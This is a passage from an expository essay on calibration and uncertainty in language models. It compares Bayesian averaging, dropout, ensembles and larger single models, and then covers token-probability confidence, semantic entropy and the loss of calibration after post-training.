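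A second difference comes from the network's limited capacity. Averaging several networks can give a prediction that no single network of the same size can produce. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. After one pass, its held-out loss was 3.802. Averaging the predictions of four such models, each trained separately for one pass, reduced the loss to 3.687. Even averaging four versions of one model, all saved near the end of its only pass, reduced it to 3.765.

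So a single pass doesn't always achieve everything averaging can. But Mandal and colleagues measured loss, not calibration, and their model had one token for every 18 parameters, which is far from the data-rich setting Aitchison had in mind. Training one model for four passes also gave a much lower loss, 3.365, than training four separate models for one pass each.

### Calibration without knowledge

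A language model can be perfectly calibrated and still predict poorly, like the forecaster who gave every quiz answer a 50% chance of being right. For example, it could ignore its input and always output the overall frequency of each token. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the model gives "the" a 5% chance at every position, and "the" does come next 5% of the time.

For example, suppose "peanut" and "olive" are equally common. "Peanut" comes before "butter" 90% of the time and before "oil" 10% of the time, and for "olive" these percentages are reversed. After either word, a model based on overall frequencies gives "butter" and "oil" 50% each, so its log loss is 1 bit. A model that has learned the pairs gives the correct 90% and 10%, so its log loss is 0.47 bits. Both models have an expected calibration error of zero.

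Pretraining would not produce the first model, because its log loss is needlessly high. Aitchison cites the good calibration of GPT-4 before post-training as a sign that overfitting has become less of a problem. That may well be true, but the example shows that a calibrated model can still lack a great deal of knowledge, and its calibration doesn't show where that knowledge is missing.

Averaging over weights can help with that, because it also measures how much the predictions from different weights disagree. Aitchison's equations show that a single pass and the Bayesian average minimize the same loss, which depends only on the final prediction. A single network that reproduced the average perfectly would still give 50/50 in both cases of the rabbit-or-duck example. Aitchison doesn't claim otherwise, and expects Bayesian inference to remain essential in science and statistics, where the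 goal is to understand how uncertain we are given limited data.

### Beyond single-pass pretraining

L(w) is an average over text from the same source as the training data. If that source almost never produces a certain kind of input, bad predictions on that input hardly affect L(w). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models of the time on prediction-market questions selected by date. All five were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.40. Part of this error may come from post-training rather than from unfamiliar questions.

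Aitchison's argument doesn't account for distribution shift, but Bayesian averaging doesn't reliably help with it. Izmailov and colleagues' nearly exact posterior did badly on corrupted images.

The argument also applies poorly to post-training. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, so its objective is not L(w) even if every example is new. Other kinds of post-training minimize log loss, but often with several passes over a small dataset. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier studies found that post-training significantly worsens the calibration of token probabilities.

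*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of repetition. The researchers further trained existing models on materials science, varying the share of facts that appeared only once in the data. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used the frequency of each chemical formula as the model's confidence in it. After one epoch, the calibration error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was about the same regardless of the share of these facts. After three or five epochs, the error increased with that share. These results support Aitchison's claim about single passes and suggest that repetition harms calibration most for facts with the least supporting data.

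However, a single pass over a small dataset may teach a model too little. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), training for several epochs on a limited amount of mathematical text improved accuracy before overfitting began. Aitchison accepts that Bayesian methods can still help in such cases, and notes that researchers have used them to adapt large models to small datasets, but expects these cases to become rarer as datasets grow.

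Pretraining is now moving away from using each text only once. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) estimated that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would have needed 10.8 trillion tokens for full training, while the world's stock of high-quality text was about 9 trillion. Chai and Xiong report that pretraining increasingly repeats data, and Mandal and colleagues describe training for several epochs as "becoming the standard". Some repetition also occurs within a single pass, because web text contains many duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes removing these duplicates as a central tool in building a pretraining corpus.

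By Aitchison's reasoning, averaging is more likely to help when developers have more computing power than they can use on fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that ensembles improve results under those conditions.

### How dropout disappeared from pretraining

Developers followed similar reasoning when they gave up dropout, and with it Monte Carlo dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline. In 2012, dropout's inventors switched off half of the units at each step, a rate of 0.5. Liu and colleagues give a rate of 0.3 for the original transformer and 0.1 for BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Meta's 2023 LLaMA paper reports no dropout.

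*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used a dropout rate of 0.3 only for its large English–German translation model. It used 0.1 for the base model and for the large English–French model, which was trained on eight times as many sentence pairs as the English–German one. Dropout was clearly useful at the time, since removing it lowered the base model's English–German translation score from 25.8 to 24.6.

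Xue and colleagues showed how its value depends on repetition. They trained a version of T5 to fill in missing tokens, using either plentiful text or 134 million tokens repeated 256 times, and measured its accuracy on held-out text:

| Training text | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| Repeated 256 times | 61.7% | 62.9% |

They also list GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla and Gopher among the large models trained without dropout. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs, used dropout.

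Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of dropout in single-pass pretraining. They trained BERT-base on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and versions of the Pythia model with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on about 1.1 billion tokens. They compared training without dropout to training with rates up to 0.3 and to "early dropout", which stops after the first 35% of training. The models trained without dropout had the lowest loss. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage. Removing dropout brought only a marginal improvement on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

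These models are tiny by current standards, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether dropout would have improved uncertainty estimates. *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) also found signs that dropout may help models with fewer than 100 million parameters even when data are plentiful. Still, the results are consistent with what developers of much larger models had already decided.

Developers still use dropout when they repeat data. Liu and colleagues switched it on when they fine-tuned BERT for two or three epochs. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) used a dropout rate of 0.1 for models trained for ten epochs and no dropout for English models trained for one. Mandal and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for models trained for 32 epochs.

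A shortage of fresh text might therefore bring dropout back to pretraining, but developers have other ways to prevent overfitting. Kim and colleagues got good results by using weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at 30 times its usual strength. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found strong weight decay effective. Unlike dropout, weight decay has no random component that a user could leave on after training to compare several outputs.

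### Why users can't just switch dropout on

Monte Carlo dropout works on networks trained with dropout. This training optimizes the weights to predict well on average over many patterns of missing units, and Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation of the spread of predictions as posterior uncertainty depends on it. Training without dropout optimizes only the predictions of the complete network.

Suppose two networks both give the answer 1. The first adds 0.5 and 0.5 from two units, while the second subtracts 100 from 101. If one unit drops out, the first network's answer changes to 0.5 and the second's to 101 or −100. The second answer changes about 200 times as much, even though the two networks may have learned equally well. Training with dropout would have discouraged the second arrangement, but ordinary training would not.

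*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports a test in which researchers applied dropout to a large language model only when it answered questions. Dropping just 1% of the outputs in some of its higher layers lowered accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%. With a little random noise added to the same kind of outputs instead, accuracy was 70.8%.

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, found a partial solution for networks that predict numbers. If such a network had trained without dropout, its predictions quickly got worse as the dropout rate increased. At very low rates the predictions stayed good, but the spread was much too small. Ledda and colleagues corrected its size by multiplying every variance σ_n² by

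C = (1/N) Σ (y_n − ŷ_n)² / σ_n²,

which they calculated from N examples with known answers. If the squared errors are on average four times the variances, C is 4 and every standard deviation doubles. With this correction, the method could compete with conventional Monte Carlo dropout on eight standard datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks.

Multiplying every spread by the same constant doesn't change which inputs have the largest spread, so the correction can help only if dropping units already changes the predictions most on the inputs the network gets wrong. Ledda and colleagues didn't test whether this is true of language models.

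## Is one large model a better use of compute than several smaller ones?

Even if averaging still improves predictions after a single pass through the data, developers may get more from spending the same money on one larger model. This cost argument against ensembles has three premises:

1. An ensemble multiplies the cost of training, storing and running a model by the number of members.
2. One larger model at the same cost predicts better than the ensemble.
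3. The larger model's own confidence is as useful as the ensemble's, so nothing is lost by giving up the other members.

### What the same budget buys

The first premise is true of deep ensembles. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that the compute they need grows linearly with the number of members.

A language model's training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. According to the Chinchilla scaling rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, developers get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute by increasing N and D together, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute then grows with the square of N, so the compute used to train a five-member ensemble could instead train one model with √5, or about 2.24, times as many parameters as each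 member, on 2.24 times as much data.

The following options all cost the same to train:

| | Five small models | One model, more text | One model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters per model | 10 billion | 22.4 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 200 billion | 447 billion | 200 billion |
| Parameters to store | 50 billion | 22.4 billion | 50 billion |
| Relative compute per answer | 5 | 2.24 | 5 |

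The 22.4-billion-parameter model needs less than half as much storage and inference compute as the ensemble, but more than twice as much training text. If that text doesn't exist, the developer has to choose between the ensemble and the 50-billion-parameter model, which need the same amounts of storage, compute and text.

### Larger image classifiers matched ensembles

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with one wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newer test set. Their improvements over a single small network were also correlated across individual images, at 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the newer one. The improvements of two equally good ensembles would have been about as correlated.

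This result bears on uncertainty because an ensemble's Brier score is better than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions. If the answer is rabbit, the two models that gave 99% to rabbit and 99% to duck have Brier scores, summed over both classes, of 0.0002 and 1.9602, which average 0.98. The ensemble's 50/50 prediction scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.48 is the variance. Disagreement on an image therefore measures how much averaging helps there, and Abe and colleagues found that a larger network tends to help on the same images.

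Abe and colleagues also examined the common belief that ensembles detect unfamiliar data because their members disagree more about it. The members did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain about those images on its own. When the members were equally uncertain about familiar and unfamiliar images, they disagreed nearly as much on both. Exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem, by contrast, produced more variance on unfamiliar data even after a similar adjustment. The researchers therefore advise caution in treating ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

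Ensembles were not unusually robust either. Across 137 classifiers on one benchmark and 78 on another, performance on familiar images largely predicted performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they combined different architectures.

These experiments support the second premise of the compute argument for image classifiers, though Abe and colleagues note that a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy to train. They support the third premise less well. Anyone with an ensemble can measure how much its members disagree about a new image without knowing the correct label. The larger network may predict that image's label better, but it doesn't provide this measure of disagreement.

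### Cheap ensembles inside a large model

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) at Google reached a similar conclusion about size but kept a form of ensemble. They tested image models at three sizes, with each step up taking about four times the compute. One larger model tended to outperform four models of the next size down.

They therefore looked for ensembles that cost little more than one network. Their choice, BatchEnsemble, gives all members the same weight matrix W and lets member i rescale its entries:

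W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ).

Here r_i and s_i are two short lists of numbers, and ∘ multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of their product. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Plex uses this method in some of the later layers and also changes the last layer. In the text models, that change is meant to make uncertainty rise far from the training examples.

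The largest text version had about 880 million parameters. Tran and colleagues started from Google's pretrained T5 models and added the new parts only in fine-tuning, because they lacked the compute to repeat pretraining. The resulting model outperformed a full deep ensemble at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at working out what a chatbot user wants. Monte Carlo dropout did best on the third language task, detecting toxic comments.

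Plex also provides evidence against relying on size alone. On the language tasks, the choice of uncertainty method affected calibration more than model size did, and the medium-sized Plex model was on average better calibrated than the large model without Plex's additions. In the image experiments, lower pretraining loss correlated more strongly with a higher overall reliability score (an absolute correlation of 0.98) than with a higher score on its uncertainty component (0.76).

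### Does disagreement disappear in large models?

If large networks already behave like ensembles internally, an ensemble of them may reveal less uncertainty than an ensemble of small ones. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case where this must happen, an ensemble whose members are each an average of several networks. Suppose the probabilities that separately trained networks give to "rabbit" have a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging the networks in groups of four reduces the standard deviation between groups to 0.10, and groups of sixteen reduce it to 0.05. The groups disagree less because of the averaging, even though the networks have learned nothing more.

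The total disagreement has not gone anywhere. It splits into two parts:

disagreement of all networks = disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups.

As the groups grow, the second part accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Kirsch showed this by regrouping 24 image classifiers in steps, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Disagreement between the groups shrank and became somewhat less useful for distinguishing familiar images from photographs of house numbers.

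Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an ensemble, because each layer adds up signals from many units. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the networks disagreed less as they became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then searched one wide network for ten different subsets of its weights that could each classify the digits. The subsets disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

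These results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges, and none of the experiments used language models. The digit experiment also shows that smaller disagreement isn't necessarily a worse warning sign. As the networks became wider, their disagreement shrank but became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. Low disagreement between large models could mean that they have learned more or that internal averaging hides what they haven't learned. Distinguishing these explanations requires an estimate of how much the models still have to learn.

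### When the text runs out

In the studies above, a shortage of data was unlikely to limit the larger models. Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case, a developer with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. They repeated the text and enlarged the model until neither helped. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters overfitted and so did worse than one with 600 million.

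Strong weight decay prevented this, and held-out loss then fell steadily with size. For N billion parameters, the fitted curve was

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02.

However large a single model becomes, this curve never goes below 3.43. Kim and colleagues compared that limit with the limits for ensembles, whose predictions they combined by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling:

| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
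|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
| Number of such members, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Number and size of members | 3.17 |

The tuned members trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so each one overfitted more. This was worthwhile because averaging cancels errors that the members don't share. Kim and colleagues also mention a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. According to the theory, if either the wheels or the headlights are enough to identify a car in the training images, one network tends to learn only one of these clues, while different members of an ensemble may learn different ones.

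The limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a loss below 3.43. The members have to be large enough, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not have reached a loss that low.

Ensembles are also a poor substitute for using the available text fully, as Mandal and colleagues' experiment showed. Kim and colleagues trained each of their 300-million-parameter ensemble members on the text at least 16 times.

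To see whether the advantage lasts with more data, they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. They estimate that, at 200 million tokens, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of 3.17. The fitted curves predict a similar advantage for larger datasets, but even 1.6 billion tokens is thousands of times less than today's leading models are trained on.

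A test with an existing model came closer to current practice. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the dataset developers' settings. Smaller batches and repeated text had already raised a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the ensemble added the other 4.8 percentage points.

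Running eight models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but a developer can avoid this through distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model of the same size on this text mixed with the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the usual way. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

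Distillation preserves the better predictions but not the disagreement, because the user receives only one network.

### What an ensemble can reveal

Kim and colleagues measured how much ensembles improve predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues connected that improvement to uncertainty. Let E be the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because text is partly unpredictable. For a calibrated model, all loss above E is epistemic. If L̄ is the members' average loss and L_ens is the loss of their pooled prediction, then

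L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E).

The first bracket is the ensemble spread, which is how much pooling the members' predictions reduces the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of epistemic loss because it is large when the members disagree. The second bracket is the invisible part. It includes any errors the members share, so comparing their predictions can't reveal it.

If everyone who knows the drawing sees a rabbit, E is zero. The two models that gave 99% to rabbit and 99% to duck then have log losses of 0.01 and 6.64 bits, which average 3.33. Averaging their log probabilities and rescaling gives a pooled prediction of 50/50, which has a loss of 1 bit. The visible part is the difference, 2.33 bits, and the invisible part is the remaining 1 bit. If both models had predicted 50/50, the visible part would be zero and the invisible part would still be 1 bit.

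With this method of pooling, the spread also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pooled prediction and each member's prediction, so computing it for a new input doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread for 72 groups of publicly available language models. Some of the models came from Marin, the open research project behind Kim and colleagues' work. In 2026, Marin released three separately trained copies of its Delphi models at each of eleven sizes. The estimated spread fell from 0.031 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) per byte of text for the smallest Delphi models (447 million parameters) to 0.016 for the largest (9.7 billion). This agrees with Kirsch's observation that the predictions of larger networks differ less. But the members' total epistemic loss fell faster, from about 0.33 to 0.11 nats per byte, so the share of that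 loss visible as spread rose from 9% to 14%.

In each family of models, two power laws describe the trend:

visible part ≈ c N^(−γ)

invisible part ≈ A N^(−α).

For DataDecide, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, γ is 0.16 and α is 0.24 when the training text is C4, a large collection of web pages. Making these models ten times larger cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 43%. The invisible part shrank faster in all six families. But in the central projections for models with a trillion parameters, the visible share is still only 13% to 33%, so most of what such models have left to learn would produce no disagreement.

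These shares depend on E, which nobody knows. The best model in the study had a loss of 0.334 nats per byte on the test text, so E can't be higher than that, and the fitted curves suggest it is at least 0.26. If E were below roughly 0.14, the visible share would fall with size in all five public families instead of rising. The measured spread doesn't depend on E.

A separate test asked whether disagreement shows where a model lacks knowledge. The researchers estimated each model's ignorance in a given passage from how far its predictions differed from those of a stronger reference model. They then tried to predict this gap from either the ensemble's spread or the entropy of one member's prediction. The results for the largest models in each family were:

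| Family | Variation explained by ensemble spread | Variation explained by one model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

Entropy is a poor guide here because it is also high when many continuations are equally good. But entropy did better than spread at every size for the researchers' own small models, which predict text one character at a time. The reference models may also share some of the smaller models' mistakes, which this test would miss. Still, the results weaken the case for replacing an ensemble with one model's confidence, at least for language models with hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

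### When would an ensemble win?

Because the spread falls slowly with size, there may be a size beyond which several models predict better than one larger model with the same training budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive it from the spread law and a Chinchilla-style loss law,

L(N, D) = E + a N^(−η) + b D^(−η).

Here η describes how fast a single model's whole epistemic loss falls, whereas α above described only the invisible part. The derivation has four steps:

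1. When N and D are in the best proportion, the two terms after E are equal. Each member's loss is therefore E + 2a N^(−η).
2. Pooling S members saves (1 − 1/S) c N^(−γ). The factor 1 − 1/S appears because c describes a very large ensemble, and a few members show only part of its spread.
3. With the same total compute, a single model has √S times the parameters and √S times the data. Compared with one member, it saves 2a (1 − S^(−η/2)) N^(−η).
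4. The ensemble has the lower loss if its saving is larger, which is the case when

N > [2a (1 − S^(−η/2)) / (c (1 − 1/S))]^(1/(η − γ)).

The formula gives a finite size whenever η is larger than γ, as it is in all the families they fitted.

The larger model removes a fraction 1 − S^(−η/2) of a member's epistemic loss, so the ensemble does better if it reveals a larger fraction. With η = 0.25, an ensemble of two has to reveal more than 8%, and one of five more than 18%. A pair of DataDecide models with 1.3 billion parameters each reveals about 6%.

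The paper's appendix contains the numbers for a worked example with DataDecide. For a single model, the fitted loss is 0.334 + 0.240 C^(−0.128), where C is N × D in units of 10¹⁹. One of the models has 371 million parameters and trained on 29.5 billion tokens. If larger models keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters, C is about 7.9 N², with N in billions. Doubling the compute then saves 0.0157 N^(−0.257), while pooling two models saves 0.0108 N^(−0.162). In thousandths of a nat per byte, the savings are:

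| Parameters per member | Pooling two models | One model with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 billion | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 500 billion | 4.0 | 3.2 |

A pair would therefore overtake the larger model at about 50 billion parameters per member. By the same calculation, an ensemble of five would need about 1.4 trillion parameters per member.

Neither figure is precise. The largest DataDecide model has only 1.3 billion parameters, so the first figure is an extrapolation of about 40-fold and the second of about 1,000-fold. The exponents for the two savings are also close together, so a 10% error in the ratio of their coefficients changes the crossover by a factor of about 2.7. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' own range for DataDecide pairs is 20 billion to 750 billion parameters per member, and it reflects only the uncertainty about E. For Pythia pairs, compared with a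 single model of twice the size trained on the same text, their range is 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion.

In measurements on ordinary web text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger single model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, which the theory predicts, but it seldom closed.

In one comparison, the result depended on how much text the single model was trained on. Two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.5594. They beat a single model with 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of text, which had a loss of 0.5650, but tied with a model with 598 million parameters trained on 24% more text. All these models were partway through their planned training, so the comparison is less reliable than one between finished models.

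Ensembles did better on specialized material, such as chess games, folk tunes in text notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematics. Their members disagreed more on this material, sometimes several times more, and many ensembles outperformed single models that used the same compute. Abe and colleagues had found no such advantage for image classifiers on unfamiliar data, but they used a different test. They asked whether ensembles did better than their performance on familiar images would predict, not whether they outperformed single models that used the same compute.

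### Scarce compute and scarce data

When compute is the main constraint and fresh text is plentiful, the second premise of the cost argument mostly holds. At the sizes researchers have measured, a larger model trained on more text usually predicts ordinary text better than an ensemble with the same training budget. It also costs less to run, which matters more as the number of users grows. The main doubt is about very large models, because the extrapolated point at which a pair starts to outperform a single larger model may lie within the range of sizes that developers already train.

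The same premise fails when data are scarce, because the developer can no longer use half of the extra budget for new text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, even making a single model larger without limit would not have matched three small models. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. After three years at these rates, developers would have 64 times as much compute but only 9% more text.

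The third premise is doubtful in both situations, because a larger model's confidence doesn't measure disagreement. How much users lose as a result is less clear. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement predicted gaps in knowledge better than entropy did for most of the language models they tested, but it reveals only a minority of those gaps.

Even if developers return to ensembles in pretraining, users may not be able to see where the models disagree. A developer can train several models to make better use of limited text, then distill them into one and release only that. Sharing most of the training among an ensemble's members reduces the compute it needs, but the members then disagree much less than fully separate models.

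## Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

Developers who train only one model can still use its predictive distribution. An image classifier's distribution is easy to use because it covers a fixed list of labels. Ensembles of classifiers also rely on this list, since they average their members' probabilities for each label. A chatbot instead answers in free text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten tokens, and many of them express the same answer.

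Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a model has these probabilities of writing each reply:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 |
| "It is Paris" | 0.30 |
| "Paris, France" | 0.20 |
| "Lyon" | 0.10 |

The most likely text has a probability of only 40%, but the texts that name Paris have a combined probability of 90%. Splitting an answer's probability among several wordings can even make a wrong answer the most likely text. If the three wordings had probabilities of 30%, 20% and 15%, and "Lyon" had 35%, the most likely text would be "Lyon", although Paris would have a combined probability of 65%.

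Wording also distorts the measured disagreement between models. If one model always writes "Paris" and another always writes "It is Paris", the entropy formula gives 1 bit of disagreement, the maximum for two models, even though their answers are the same.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). For free text, researchers need a rule that combines many token probabilities into one number.

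### From tokens to a confidence score

The simplest rule uses the probability of the whole answer. A language model gives every token a probability that depends on the question x and the tokens already written. Programming interfaces report the natural logarithm of this probability, the logprob. For an answer y with n tokens, the logprobs add up to

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1)), for i = 1 to n.

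This sum penalizes length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Length normalization therefore averages the logprobs before converting them back:

confidence = exp[(1/n) log p(y | x)] = p(y | x)^(1/n).

Both answers now score 0.9. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this score as their token-based measure when they compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*.

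Normalization creates a new problem, because easy tokens can mask an uncertain one. Suppose that in the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" has 0.15. The normalized confidence is 72%, although the only token that carries the answer has a probability of 15%. This score is an average over tokens, not the probability of any event, so it can be badly calibrated even when the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

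Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows the model the question and its proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The researcher reads the probability of the token for "True". This is P(True).

With the second prompt, the model again chooses from a fixed list of labels, true and false. "Paris" and "It is Paris" no longer split the probability between them, because the model evaluates each separately. Kadavath and colleagues reported encouraging calibration for P(True), and better results when the second prompt also included other answers the model had sampled.

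A model can still be far too certain of a single-token answer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe for developers, describes a similar test in which GPT-4o judges whether a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer a question fully. The biography only partly covers one question, about the concepts Lovelace developed with Charles Babbage, yet the model gives "True" a probability of 99.59%. The recipe warns that this probability measures how certain the classification is and doesn't show whether it is correct.

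Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and colleagues took a third approach in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). Gal had earlier helped to develop Monte Carlo dropout. Their method samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy over groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x),

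where p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In the Paris example, the entropy over the four texts is 1.85 bits, but over the two meanings it is 0.47 bits. A simpler version replaces p(c | x) with the share of samples in each group and so requires no logprobs.

Semantic entropy depends on how finely the grouping rule separates meanings. "1879" implies "the 1870s", but the reverse is false, so the two answers go into different groups even if the user would accept either. Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any particular answer, as Tao and colleagues note. A model that knows French geography perfectly will still produce high entropy when asked to name any city in France. Because all the samples come from one set of weights, a mistake the model makes every time produces no entropy.

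Sampling requires extra computation and adds noise. If a group's true probability is 70%, its share among ten samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. With fifty samples, the typical error is about 6 points.

### How pretraining can calibrate meanings

Pretraining scores a model only on predicting the next token, but in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple explain how its confidence in the meaning of an answer can still be calibrated. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and define the model's semantic confidence as the probability of the largest group. If 90% of the answers mean Paris, for example, the semantic confidence is 90%. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right.

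The explanation has three steps:

1. Correcting miscalibration lowers the log loss, and this holds for meanings too. If answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the correction multiplies the probability of every text in the largest group by 6/7 and that of every other text by 4/3. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its semantic confidence would lower its loss.
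2. Pretraining makes the improvements that are easy to learn. This is an assumption, and existing theory supports only a weaker version of it.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer. Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to start adjusting at the first token. The token "It" could begin "It is Paris" or "It is Lyon", so the right change to its probability depends on which of them is likely to follow. If the network can already compute how likely it is to end up in the largest group, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment.

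The third step only requires the model to represent how often it would give each answer. The model doesn't need to have the right answer, so a weak model can be well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions. Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because the argument for calibration depends on training with log loss. Reasoning before answering can also break it, since a model that hasn't yet worked through a hard problem usually can't predict which answer it will reach.

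They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. For every question, they sampled 50 answers. They compared final answers directly in most of the mathematics tests, and used another language model to group the rest by meaning. The results broadly matched the predictions:

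| | Answers directly | Reasons first (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, mostly overconfident on harder ones |

Base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in a word or a full sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Earlier studies, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size.

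Another experiment tested the third step of the explanation more directly. The researchers gave five Qwen base models a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter was trained to output the model's own distribution of final answers as soon as it saw a school mathematics problem. Where the adapter learned this well, the original model was well calibrated. The adapter learned poorly when the original model reasoned before answering, and also when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This correlation supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it, and it rests on only 15 combinations of model and answer style.

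The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. If 80% of the relevant web text repeats a myth, a model minimizes log loss by giving the myth a probability of 80%.

### Why post-training changes the probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was about ten times as large, at 0.074.

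A small calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. Let p be the probability with which the model gives the first answer. Its expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.6. But if training gives it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

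which is highest at p = 1. The reward favours giving the likelier answer every time, so the output probabilities stop reflecting the 40% chance that this answer is wrong. In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect.

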